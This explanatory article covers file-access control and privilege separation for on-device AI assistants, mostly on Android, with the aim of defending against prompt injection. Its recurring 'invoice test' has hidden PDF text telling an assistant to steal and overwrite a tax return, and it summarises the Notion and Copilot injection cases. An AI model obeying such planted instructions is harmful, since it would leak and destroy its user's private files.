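# Privilege separation and file-access control for on-device AI assistants

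## Why a file from another application is a risk to an assistant

An on-device AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to read files or operate applications on a person's own phone or computer. The model may run on the device or on a company's server. Many of the files the assistant opens arrived through a messaging app, a browser download, or a folder shared with colleagues. Whoever wrote such a file can include instructions in the text that the model reads.

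Two older techniques limit the damage. File-access control determines which programs may read or change which files. Privilege separation splits a system into parts so that the part handling untrusted input has little authority, where authority means everything a program can read, change, send or start at a given moment. Operating systems had both long before language models existed, but they were designed for a different kind of failure and may not fully suit assistants. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranks two risks highest: agents that act outside their intended scope, for instance after reading planted instructions, and agents' access to private data.

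### How a computer decides who may open a file

Suppose Alice keeps her tax return on her laptop. A process is a running program, so her browser and her mail program are two processes, each with its own memory. A user account is the identity a process runs under, and the programs Alice starts run under hers. A permission is a particular form of access, such as being able to read a payslip but not write to it. An access control list records who holds which permissions on a file. The list for the tax return might let Alice read and write it and her accountant only read it. The definitions of permission and access control list follow *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which set much of the field's vocabulary.

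Alice can edit the access list on her own file. Mandatory access control adds rules that she cannot edit. For example, an administrator can bar the printing service from every home folder, whatever the lists on the files allow. A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and services a program can reach, and is enforced from outside the program. A sandboxed game can open only its own saved scores. A broker is a trusted component that carries out a sensitive request for a less trusted program, or gives it access to one item. The usual example is the file picker, which shows Alice all her documents and gives a photo editor only the one she clicks. A file grant is the resulting permission for one program to access one named file or folder.

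In practice, access control lists name people and accounts and seldom distinguish between two programs that the same person has started, which matters a great deal for assistants. On a traditional desktop, a calculator that Alice runs can open her tax return. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, attribute this weakness to the work of keeping the names on the lists current, which is feasible for accounts but not for processes that start and stop every minute.

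Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. A Unix program requests a file by passing its name to the operating system without a credential, and the system grants or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. An assistant running under Alice's account therefore has access to the tax return even when its task is to read something else.

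### OpenSSH and the idea of splitting a program

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the remedy of least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. The standard示example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. In its early versions, the process that handled each incoming connection held superuser rights (complete control of the machine) for as long as the connection lasted. One error in the code that parsed network packets could give control of the whole computer to someone who had not logged in.

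Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. A small monitor keeps the superuser rights and starts a child process. The child moves into an empty directory where it cannot create files and switches to an otherwise unused account before communicating over the network. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request against a table of what is currently permitted. At the start of a connection, the table allows only two requests. After the key exchange, it allows only the check of the user's name, and after that check, the various ways of proving identity. The monitor shuts down if it receives a request the table does not allow.

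The designers made the requests as narrow as they could. The child never receives the server's private key; it can only submit a value and get a signature back. It also has no right to open a terminal, so when it needs one, the monitor opens it and passes the child the open handle. The monitor is acting as a broker, much as a file picker does on a modern phone.

About two thirds of the code, including libraries, ended up in the unprivileged part. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws that had let an attacker become superuser, and found that the split would have contained all five. One of them was in an outside compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

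Two differences make OpenSSH's approach less effective for an assistant. First, the monitor's table works because a login always needs the same few operations in the same order, and nobody can write such a table for "help me with my paperwork". Second, after login the child runs under the user's account, so an attacker who controls the child also controls all of that user's files. OpenSSH protects the machine from its users and from strangers, but it does little to protect a user's files from a compromised program running under her own account. An assistant does all its work under the user's account.

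### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm without any programming error. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, where the operators had given it permission to write. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

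Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not indicate which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The staff at Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two roles, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise access to it. With capabilities, a user cannot gain access to a file by supplying only its name.

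*The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows how to get this effect on an ordinary system. A small launcher with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open handle to the compiler, so the compiler no longer looks anything up by name. File grants apply the same idea to documents.

An assistant is designed to act as the user's deputy, using the user's authority to carry out tasks, but it also reads material from people who don't have that authority.

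### What a language model adds

File permissions control who may read a file, but not what its text can cause once a model has read it. This hardly matters for a PDF viewer, because the viewer's code determines what happens next and the words on the page are only displayed. A language model, however, receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the file's contents as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

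Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model is likely to read, without having to address the model directly. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also described delivering injections by email, hiding them in images, and using a short first injection to make the model fetch a longer one.

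The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology has no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC official as saying that a complete fix may never come. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that he advises reducing the risk and impact, and avoiding uses where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

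Least privilege is the natural way to limit the damage a hostile file can do, but it is harder to apply to an assistant than it sounds. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, observe that agents by default run as a single principal (one identity for access control) with every tool available at every step. Since any token in the input can influence the next action, one hostile paragraph could cause the agent to use any of those tools.

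Trimming the set of tools requires knowing which ones the task needs. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) contrast agents with Android apps. An app has a fixed purpose and its developer can list the permissions it requires, while an agent has only a sentence from the user to go on. In their example, a request to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for software projects, requires only access to that page and write access to its comment box. A follow-up request to summarise the issue needs different permissions, and by then the agent has read text that outsiders may have written, which makes it a poor judge of what it should be allowed to do next.

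A designer also cannot forbid the model to act on anything it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation has to affect an agent's behaviour, or the agent could never learn to use the tool. Similarly, an invoice can contain a legitimate instruction, such as a request to include a reference number with the payment. An attack differs from such an instruction in who wrote it and how far it departs from what the user wanted, and a file permission records neither. Kim and colleagues add a variant with no planted command, in which a user asks an agent to find an installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a fake one. The equivalent for an invoice is a false bank account number.

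The evidence on how often these attacks succeed has changed. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on Willison's weblog, reports results that Anthropic published in August 2026 for Claude Code, its programming assistant. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models running in auto mode, a setting in which software screens the agent's actions in place of the user.

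That result is far better than the work of Greshake and colleagues would have led one to expect. But Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wants independent confirmation. Even if the 720 attempts were fully independent of one another, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, and a test on fixed scenarios cannot put a limit on what attackers could achieve in scenarios it left out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard works 99 per cent of the time, attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. Better models make successful attacks rarer, but a sandbox also limits the damage when one succeeds, because it withholds the tax return however persuasive the malicious text is.

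### Three conditions, and where the model runs

An injection can steal data when the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and has an outbound channel, meaning any way for data to leave the device or reach another party. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, the theft fails.

Some outbound channels are easy to overlook. A web address can carry stolen text out when the assistant requests it, loads an image from it, or displays it as a link that the user clicks. Willison describes an attack on the note-taking service Notion in September 2025, in which a PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background for Notion's agent to read a client list, build a web address out of it, and pass that address to the search tool. In a case from May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without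 approval, and opening such a message could fetch an image from an attacker's server.

The trifecta covers theft but not destruction, because an agent can overwrite a document without an outbound channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last condition to include any agent that can "change state or communicate externally". Under this rule, an agent should satisfy no more than two of the three conditions in a session unless a person, or some other reliable check, supervises it.

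None of these conditions depends on where the model runs. Running the model locally improves privacy because the file's contents don't have to travel to a company that operates the model on a server. But it does not block the web requests, messages and uploads that the assistant can start on its own, and Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that poisoned files can inject instructions into offline models as well. In this attack, a local model with permission to send email is more dangerous than a remote one that can only display an answer.

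### The invoice test

One example makes different systems comparable. A PDF invoice arrives in a messaging app, and the user asks the assistant for the total due. Hidden text in the PDF instructs the assistant to find the user's tax return, send it to a stranger, and then overwrite the original. Assume the worst, that the model complies. Four questions then settle how much harm it can do:

1. What else can the assistant read, besides the invoice?
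2. What can it change?
3. What can it send, or do in other applications?
4. Who decides on each access or action, and when?

"The user decides" can mean that the user picks a file or that the user confirms an action. Users pick files anyway in the course of a task. A confirmation, in which the system asks before a particular action goes ahead, interrupts the task, and people stop reading the prompts. In the study that Anthropic published alongside its injection results, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The testers were developers using a coding tool, so the figure may not apply to someone on a phone who sees a rare and plainly worded prompt. The result still suggests that a design that relies on confirmation alone is weak.

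The hidden text can make the assistant report the wrong total, a harm that none of the four questions covers. No access rule prevents this, because the assistant has to read the invoice and answer.

The test has two variants. In one, the user gives the assistant this single file through a file picker or a share button. If the assistant has no access beyond that file, it is like the compiler with the open handle. The hidden text can name the tax return, but the assistant can't use that name to open it. The assistant can still reach anything it already had access to, such as earlier conversations or the user's contacts, so granting a single file limits the risk only as far as the assistant's other access is limited.

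In the other variant, the assistant finds the invoice on its own in a shared folder it is allowed to search. The user never chose the file and may not know it exists. The same permission covers everything else in the folder, so if the tax return is there too, the first step of the attack needs no further access.

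## Android: how one app gets another app's file

Programs on a traditional desktop share the user's account. Android runs on Linux and uses the same account-based permissions, but it gives each app its own account. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* documentation, Android assigns each app a unique user ID, the number Linux uses to identify an account, and runs the app in its own process under that ID. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then separates apps from each other as it would separate people sharing a computer.

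Every app also has a private directory. In newer apps, the default settings let only the app's own user ID read, write or enter it. If an invoice arrives in a messaging app and stays in that app's directory, the assistant cannot open it.

An app can loosen the settings on files it owns, however, and some apps used to make their data readable by everyone. The Android Open Source Project blames this practice for data leaks and confused deputy flaws. SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) adds mandatory rules that the app cannot change. It gives each process a label, and a system-wide policy determines what processes with that label may do. In Android 5, all third-party apps had the same label, so Android separated them mainly by user ID. Since Android 9, each ordinary app that targets that version or later has its own SELinux sandbox and cannot open its data to everyone. (An app's target is the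 Android version whose rules its developer has adopted.) According to Google's *Storage updates in Android 11*, an app that targets Android 11 cannot read another app's data directory, even if the other app is old and has left its files open.

Escaping this sandbox generally requires compromising the kernel, and hidden instructions in an invoice do not do that. Even if the model follows them completely, the assistant still requests files under its own user ID, so the kernel denies it access to other apps' private files.

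### Shared storage and the PDF other apps cannot see

Apps save photos, downloads and other files that should outlast the app in shared storage, which many apps use. Android 10 introduced rules for this area, called scoped storage, but let apps opt out. Apps that target Android 11 or later must follow them. According to the Android Open Source Project, one aim of the rules is to protect "sensitive user documents downloaded to Download or other folders".

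Android keeps an index of shared files called MediaStore, with collections for images, videos, audio and downloads. It attributes each media file to one app, normally the app that created it. As Google's *Access media files from shared storage* explains, an app needs no permission to read and change its own files. To read photos, videos or audio from other apps, it needs a permission for that type of media. None of these permissions covers a PDF that another app saved to the Download folder, so the app has to use the system's file picker to access it.

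*Scoped Storage Stories* (2020), from CommonsWare, a publisher of Android programming guides, includes a sample project that demonstrates the rule. The project builds two copies of an app, which Android treats as separate apps. The first copy downloads a PDF. The second receives the general storage permission but still finds nothing in the Download folder. The demonstration dates from Android 10, but the same rule is in Google's current documentation.

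The protection depends on the type of file. Screenshots and photographs go into the images collection, so if Alice photographs her payslip, any app with the images permission can read the picture. The same app could not find the payslip if it were saved as a PDF.

An app can use Android's photo picker without the photo and video permissions because the picker gives it only the images the user selects. The Google Play policy *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* allows an app that targets Android 13 or later to request those permissions only if such a picker is not enough for its core function. The developer has to file a declaration explaining why.

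An app that can read another app's photo ordinarily still needs the user's consent to edit or delete it. The app can request consent for one item or for a group of items together. A user who trusts an app to manage media can turn on a special permission that removes most of these prompts.

### Picking one file

The Storage Access Framework is the part of Android that gives an app access to a document the user chooses. Google's *Access documents and other files from shared storage* describes the process. For the invoice, it works as follows:

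1. The assistant sends Android an intent, which is a message requesting an action. This one asks to open a document and can specify that only PDFs are wanted.
2. Android opens the system picker. Alice can browse the phone's storage and any cloud storage service that has connected itself to the picker. The assistant can suggest a starting folder.
3. Alice taps the invoice. Android returns a content address, a reference beginning with "content://" that stands for this document, and gives the assistant a grant for it.
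4. The assistant uses the address to open the file.

The picker acts as a broker here, and the grant it produces works like the open handle in Hardy's compiler example.

A grant also specifies whether the app can read the file, write to it or both. According to Google's guide, picking a document gives the app both kinds of access. The storage service behind the document may support fewer operations, and an app can delete a document only if the service supports deletion. Still, an assistant that Alice has asked to read the total on an invoice will often be able to overwrite the invoice too, which is more authority than the task needs.

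The grant lasts until the phone restarts, which may be weeks after Alice has forgotten the conversation. An app can keep it across restarts by calling takePersistableUriPermission. Google's example is a photo editor that offers the five images the user edited most recently. The guide describes the call as a step in the app's code and doesn't mention asking the user again.

An assistant's lasting grants can accumulate. Suppose Alice picks a bank statement in March, a medical letter in May and the invoice in June, and the assistant keeps all three grants. The hidden text in the invoice can then make the assistant reopen the statement and the letter. Alice chose every file herself, but for three different tasks. A developer can avoid this by keeping no lasting grants, or by letting the model use only those that belong to the current request.

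### Sharing from the messaging app

Alice can also open the invoice in the messaging app, tap the share button and choose the assistant. The messaging app then sends an intent containing a content address. This address points to the messaging app's content provider, a component through which an app offers selected data to other apps. The provider supplies the invoice's contents, so the file can stay in the messaging app's private directory.

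Android 17 began reaching Pixel phones in June 2026, according to Android Authority's *4 security upgrades in Android 17 you didn't know about* (2026). The Android 17 edition of Google's *Behavior changes* confirms that the system still grants read and write access automatically when an app shares a file this way. Google plans to change this in Android 18 and advises developers to grant the relevant permissions explicitly. A messaging app could then let the assistant read the invoice but not change it. Until then, the assistant can alter the messaging app's copy only if that app's provider accepts changes.

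Google documents that an app keeps access to a file it opens through the picker until the device restarts. Its Android 17 notes give no expiry for shared files. In either case, the assistant can make its own copy of the contents while it has access, and ending the grant does not remove that copy.

### Granting a folder

An app can ask the user to choose a folder instead of a file. The grant then covers every file in the folder and its subfolders. It also covers files added later, including ones Alice has never opened. The app can make this grant last in the same way.

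Some folders are off limits. Under Android 11 and later, the user cannot choose:

- the top level of the phone's internal storage;
- the top level of an SD card that the manufacturer considers reliable;
- the Download folder;
- the directories under Android/data and Android/obb, which hold files belonging to particular apps.

The restriction on Download prevents Alice from carelessly granting access to all her downloads. She can still pick a single file from the folder, and CommonsWare's *SAF Restrictions* points out that she can also choose a subfolder. If she creates Download/Paperwork and grants the assistant access to it, the assistant can read everything she puts there, even if she saves an invoice from a stranger alongside her tax return.

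### All-files access

A picker is impractical for some apps, such as an antivirus program that would have to ask the user for each folder. For these apps, Android has a special permission called all-files access, or MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE in an app's code. The app declares the permission and then directs the user to a settings page to switch on "Allow access to manage all files".

According to Google's *Manage all files on a storage device*, an app with all-files access can read and write all files within shared storage, including other apps' PDFs and the Download folder, and can reach the top level of SD cards and USB drives. It still cannot open directories that belong to other apps, either in their private storage or under Android/data. For example, it cannot read a tax return that an accounting app keeps in its own directory, but it can read a copy that Alice exported to Documents.

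An app that targets Android 11 or later must also pass a Google Play review before it can be published there with this permission. Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* lists the permitted uses: file management, backup, antivirus, document management, on-device search, encryption, and moving to a new phone. The access must serve the app's main purpose, and the developer must explain why narrower methods are not enough. Google does not allow the permission for apps in which the user selects individual files. The policy changes that Google has announced for 28 October 2026 concern location and contacts.

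AI assistants are not on the list. An assistant whose main purpose is to search or organise documents might fit one of the categories, and Google can also make temporary exceptions for other apps. An assistant that only summarises files the user selects should not qualify. These conditions apply to distribution through the store, so they do little to protect a user who installs an assistant from elsewhere and switches the permission on. Google also reviews the app before any invoice arrives, so it can establish that the app has a reason to search Alice's files, but not what a model will do after reading one of them.

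### Running the invoice test

In this example, one assistant has a grant for a single file, another has a grant for a folder, and a third has all-files access. None has photo permissions or earlier grants, and each can also read its own data. Other apps saved the invoice and the tax return, both as PDFs.

| | Single-file grant | Folder grant | All-files access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What else can it read?** | No other document | Everything in the folder and its subfolders | All of shared storage, but no directories belonging to other apps |
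| **What can it change?** | The invoice, if the provider allows it | Files in the folder, if the provider allows it | Nearly everything in shared storage |
| **What can it send?** | The invoice and its own data | Those, plus anything in the folder | Those, plus anything in shared storage |
| **Who decides on file access?** | Alice, for each file | Alice, once for the folder | Alice, once in settings; Google Play reviews apps in its store |

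In the first variant, Alice gives the assistant the invoice herself. The assistant with the single-file grant cannot open the tax return, but it can still send the invoice's contents to a stranger or overwrite the invoice, which may matter if this is her only copy. The assistant with the folder grant can steal and destroy the tax return if both documents are in the folder. The assistant with all-files access can search for the return anywhere in shared storage, then read, upload or overwrite it without Android asking Alice again.

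In the second variant, Alice asks for help with her paperwork and the assistant looks for documents itself. An assistant with only single-file grants cannot find the invoice, because MediaStore does not show it PDFs from other apps, so the attack cannot start until Alice picks the file. An assistant with a folder grant finds the invoice if it is in that folder, and one with all-files access can find it even in Download.

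Wider access is therefore more dangerous, because it exposes more private files and lets more text from outsiders reach the model. An attacker who gets a PDF into the Download folder may be able to influence an assistant that has all-files access, even if Alice never opens the document.

### What the picker cannot do

Once Alice picks the invoice, the picker can't stop its text from affecting the model. Hidden text could make the assistant report a false total or ask for more files. For example, the assistant might tell Alice that it needs last year's tax return to check the supplier's number, and then open the picker again. If she chose the tax return, Android would grant access as designed. The picker can show her which document she is about to share, but not whether the request came from her task or from the invoice. She can at least see the request for an unrelated file and refuse it,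 a chance she wouldn't have if the assistant had all-files access.

A file grant also places no limit on what an app sends over the network, and an assistant whose model runs on a server needs an internet connection for every request. Android 17 adds a permission for connections to devices on the local network, such as smart-home equipment and televisions, according to Help Net Security's *Android 17 second beta expands privacy controls* (2026). An app can send data to these devices only if the user grants the permission or selects a device through a system picker. The permission does not control connections to an attacker's server on the internet.

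Android checks these permissions for the app as a whole. It cannot distinguish a file request prompted by Alice's question from one prompted by the hidden text, because both come from the same user ID. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to developers who put language models in Android apps, leaves this problem to them. It warns that injected instructions could make a model read app databases, delete documents or send data out by email. It recommends giving the model a few single-purpose functions, keeping the app's permissions to a minimum, and asking the user before any risky action. An assistant built this way might have one function that reads the picked file and none that uploads it.

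That advice is sound, but the operating system does not enforce most of it. If the developer gives the model a general function for opening web addresses, the invoice can still leave the phone even though the picker works as designed. The risk grows if the assistant can also operate other apps through AppFunctions (Android's interface for offering an app's actions to assistants), accessibility services or screen automation.

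### Can an assistant find out which app saved the file?

An assistant could treat the invoice more cautiously if it had a record that the file came from a messaging app. Android's MediaStore has a field for this, OWNER_PACKAGE_NAME, which holds the identifier of the app that contributed a file. The system fills in the field from the app that adds the file, according to a code change in a copy of Android's source hosted by e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android. Google describes the field as read-only, so an app cannot simply relabel a file, but the field may be empty when Android cannot reliably determine the owner.

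Android has made the record of which app stored a file harder to read. The Android 14 edition of Google's *Behavior changes* explains that the system hides this value unless the app that stored the file is always visible to other apps, or the app asking has requested QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES, a permission to see every installed app. This protects privacy, because the owners of Alice's files would reveal which apps she uses. Google Play restricts QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES to apps that need to know about, or work with, all apps on the device. Android 15 added a separate permission to read the owner of every accessible media file, which Google's *MediaStore* reference lists without specifying which apps may hold it.

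The owner field can also be hard to look up, because it belongs to a MediaStore entry and the picker returns a document address. Android can convert a document address to a MediaStore address for files from certain built-in providers, and Google presents this mainly as a way to work with media files. An invoice may have no MediaStore entry if it comes from a cloud service or if Alice shares it straight from the messaging app's private directory. In the second case, the assistant can at least detect that the file came through the share button.

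If the assistant does obtain the record, its developer could disable sending whenever the owner is a browser or a messaging app. That would be a useful precaution, but the owner field identifies an app, not the file's author. An invoice from Alice's accountant and one from a stranger would both carry the messaging app's name. If she copies the file with another app, the copy may carry that app's name instead. A letter she scans would appear to come from her scanning app, even though someone else wrote it.

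## Android: how an assistant acts inside other apps

Android stops an assistant from opening another app's private files, but the assistant doesn't need to open them if it can get that app to do the work. It can call functions that the app's developer has set up for assistants, or operate the app's screen in a window that Android controls. It can also run as an accessibility service, a type of program meant for people with disabilities, which can read and operate almost any screen.

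### AppFunctions: one call from start to finish

An app function is a single operation that an app offers to assistants, such as creating a note or searching email. *Overview of AppFunctions*, in Google's Android developer documentation, compares these functions to the tools of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. App functions run on the phone itself and require Android 16 or later.

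Suppose Alice keeps her tax return in an accounting app that offers a function called findDocument, and she asks her assistant for last year's figures. The call goes as follows:

1. The accounting app's developer has declared findDocument in a file that lists its name, its inputs and what it returns. Android adds the function to an index when Alice installs the app.
2. The assistant searches the index. Its model chooses findDocument and fills in the input, in this case "tax return".
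3. Android checks the request. According to utzcoz, a developer who analysed Android's source code on a personal blog, the system confirms the assistant's identity, then any rules set by an employer, then the assistant's permission to call this app, and finally that the function is switched on.
4. Android starts the accounting app's service and passes it the request. The app runs its own code under its own user ID, so it can open its private directory.
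5. The app returns a result, which Android passes to the assistant. Android also logs the call.

The accounting app acts as a broker here, and its developer decides how much data the assistant can get. A function that returns only the tax due exposes far less than one that returns any document requested by name.

Since Android 17, the result can also include a file grant, which is a content address with permission to read the file, write to it, or both. Android Developers' *ExecuteAppFunctionResponse* describes this access as temporary. Like a grant from the file picker, it typically lasts until the phone restarts, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionUriGrant*, unless the app lets the assistant keep it longer. But the app's code chooses the file in response to a request the model wrote, whereas Alice chooses it herself in the picker.

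### Who may call

A caller needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) reported that early test versions reserved it for system apps in the assistant role, which meant the Google app. A later revision to Android's source code by MingWei, *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, makes it a "normal" permission, which Android grants at installation without asking the user. The revision instead restricts access by requiring the caller to be on a list stored on the device and letting the user approve or refuse its access. The change applies only where a particular feature flag is on.

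Each entry on the device's list pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, as utzcoz found, so a malicious app cannot gain access by copying Gemini's name. The system can also approve some pairs of assistant and app in advance, but a user's explicit refusal of a pair takes priority.

For now, few assistants can use this route. In May 2026, Android Developers described the connection with Gemini as a private preview for trusted testers, with only a limited number of apps and system assistants able to use the whole process. TecnoAndroid's *Ha già una gabbia per gli agenti AI, ma è vuota* reports that in practice only Google's software has access. But some integrations had already reached ordinary users before then. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) announced that Gemini could fetch photos from Samsung Gallery on the Galaxy S26 and work with calendar, notes and task apps on phones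 from several manufacturers.

An app does not need the permission to call its own functions. *An on-device agent for BikeShare* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a chat assistant built into a bicycle-hire app, using a model that runs on the phone. Its tools are three functions that list hire networks, list stations and find stations nearby. A hostile instruction that reached the model could do very little harm, because none of these functions can send a message or open a document.

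Google has also begun adding consent screens. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026), generated in late August, lists the classes behind them as additions in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface. An assistant opens a session and names the apps it needs, and Android can ask Alice to agree. Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager* also provides for settings screens that show which assistants may use which apps. According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession*, consent can last for the whole session, so an assistant that needs the same app twice in one conversation does not have to ask again. The session closes automatically after a maximum time.

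This consent covers a whole app rather than a particular call. Alice might agree because she wants the assistant to search her messages, but it could then also use the messaging app's other functions. During the changeover to the new controls, an app has to declare that it supports them. If it hasn't, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, and Alice has to find the setting herself to restrict it. Google plans to stop honouring that declaration in a future release.

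### An authorised caller with the wrong request

Suppose Alice's messaging app offers a function that sends a message to a named recipient. She shares the invoice containing hidden instructions with her assistant, and the instructions cause the model to call this function with a stranger's address. Android verifies that the assistant is genuine, that it has permission, and that the function is enabled, so the messaging app receives a well-formed request and sends the message.

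This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with an extra step. The invoice misleads the assistant, which has Alice's authority, and the assistant calls an app that has its own authority. Android checks whether the caller may make this kind of request, but not whether Alice wanted this particular one.

The messaging app has little information for judging the request. Starting with Android 17, the system gives it an empty value in place of the caller's name, which prevents an app from trusting one assistant more than another. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* had already advised developers to treat all callers alike, so that functions behave predictably. Restoring the name would not show whether Alice or the invoice had prompted the request.

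Android 17 also has a label for the reason behind an interaction. Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution* distinguishes a user's query, a task the user scheduled, and anything else, and says that privacy settings can use the label to explain an interaction. In the example, "user query" would be the natural label because Alice's question started the task, but it would not show that the recipient's address came from the PDF.

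An app's developer can still limit the damage by leaving out a risky function, switching it off for a time, or returning an error when the inputs look wrong. A messaging app could also offer a function that only prepares a draft. Alice would then see the recipient and the attachment in the app she normally uses, and the message wouldn't go out until she pressed send.

### Google's advice on excessive agency

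In its guidance for developers, Google uses the term excessive agency for a model that has unnecessary or overly broad abilities to act on other systems. It recommends giving the model narrow functions and few permissions, and checking its work in ordinary code. Services that carry out requests should verify each one rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed. Developers should also check what goes into the model and the inputs it generates for a function. For example, an accounting app that follows this advice could reject a payment the model requests to an account the user has never paid before.

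Google also recommends that a model act with the individual user's permissions instead of those of a broader administrative account. On a server with many customers, this prevents the model from opening someone else's records. It does much less on Alice's phone, because the tax return and the messaging app are both hers and the attack uses only actions she is allowed to take.

Narrow functions can also combine to give an assistant broad authority. In one of Android Developers' examples, a user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list, so it calls a search function in an email app and then a list function in a shopping app. Each function does one thing, as Google recommends, but text from the email's sender shapes the second call. The worst result here is an unwanted purchase, but if the second function sent messages, the assistant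 could send private data to a stranger in the same way. Neither app's developer can prevent this alone, because each sees only half of the task.

### Gemini's screen automation

Most apps offer no functions to assistants. Google has built Computer Control to let an assistant operate such apps through their ordinary screens. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer can use it. Gemini uses Computer Control for what Google calls screen automation.

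Gemini first looks for a connected app, which it can reach without using the screen, and turns to screen automation only if that doesn't work, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. For screen automation, Gemini opens the app on a virtual display, separate from the screen Alice is using. It takes screenshots, decides what to do, and taps, scrolls or types. 9to5Google reports that the processing takes place in the cloud, so the contents of those screens leave the phone even though the app runs on it.

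Google keeps a list of the apps that Gemini may operate. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Google delivers the list from its servers and identifies each app by name and signing certificate. Automation began in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. By 12 November, the list had 114 apps for the stable version of Android 17 and 20 more for a test version. In India, Gemini could order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy, which was not on the list.

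The list also includes Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Slack. Siddiqui found that automation may not work yet in a listed app, and gives Word and Outlook as examples. If Google does turn on automation for these apps, the risk will increase considerably, because they are much more likely than a food delivery app to hold sensitive documents, such as tax returns, and can send them to other people.

Google describes the virtual display as a secure window that gives Gemini access to limited apps and not to the rest of the phone. Android's source code contains two versions of this boundary. In the strict version, which utzcoz describes, only the apps named for the session can open on the virtual display. An older version allows everything except the component that shows permission requests. Both block that component, so Gemini cannot press "Allow" on a request for more access. A session also cannot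 start while the phone is locked.

Alice can open a live view of Gemini's progress, stop the task, or take over. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises a notification that she cannot dismiss and that stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works. These controls help only if she looks at them, and Google's main selling point is that she can do something else while Gemini works. Yet Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reports that warnings in a test version of the Google app tell users to supervise Gemini closely and hold them responsible for what it does. The warnings also advise against using screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information, and state that trained reviewers look at screenshots if the user has left the Keep Activity setting on.

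Android shows a permission request the first time Gemini tries to use an app. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had to approve Uber, Blinkit and Zomato separately when he tried them in November. 9to5Google found a setting for this permission in an earlier test version of Android, with three choices: always allow, ask every time (the default), and don't allow.

Gemini also stops before it spends money, and both Singh and Siddiqui had to complete the payment themselves. Google's promise is specific to purchases, and McCullough extends it only to "sensitive tasks, such as making a purchase". Google gives other developers stricter guidance, recommending explicit approval for deleting data, sending messages and changing critical settings as well. A rule about payments would not prevent the theft of a tax return, because sending the file involves no purchase.

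Google promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard, a settings page that shows how apps use sensitive permissions, would "soon" list any AI assistants active in the past 24 hours and the apps they had used. For AppFunctions specifically, the source code utzcoz examined already keeps a seven-day history of which assistant acted, the app it called, the type of interaction, the time and the duration. The fields utzcoz lists do not include the inputs to the call. Alice could learn from such a record that her assistant used the messaging app on Tuesday morning, but not who received the message.

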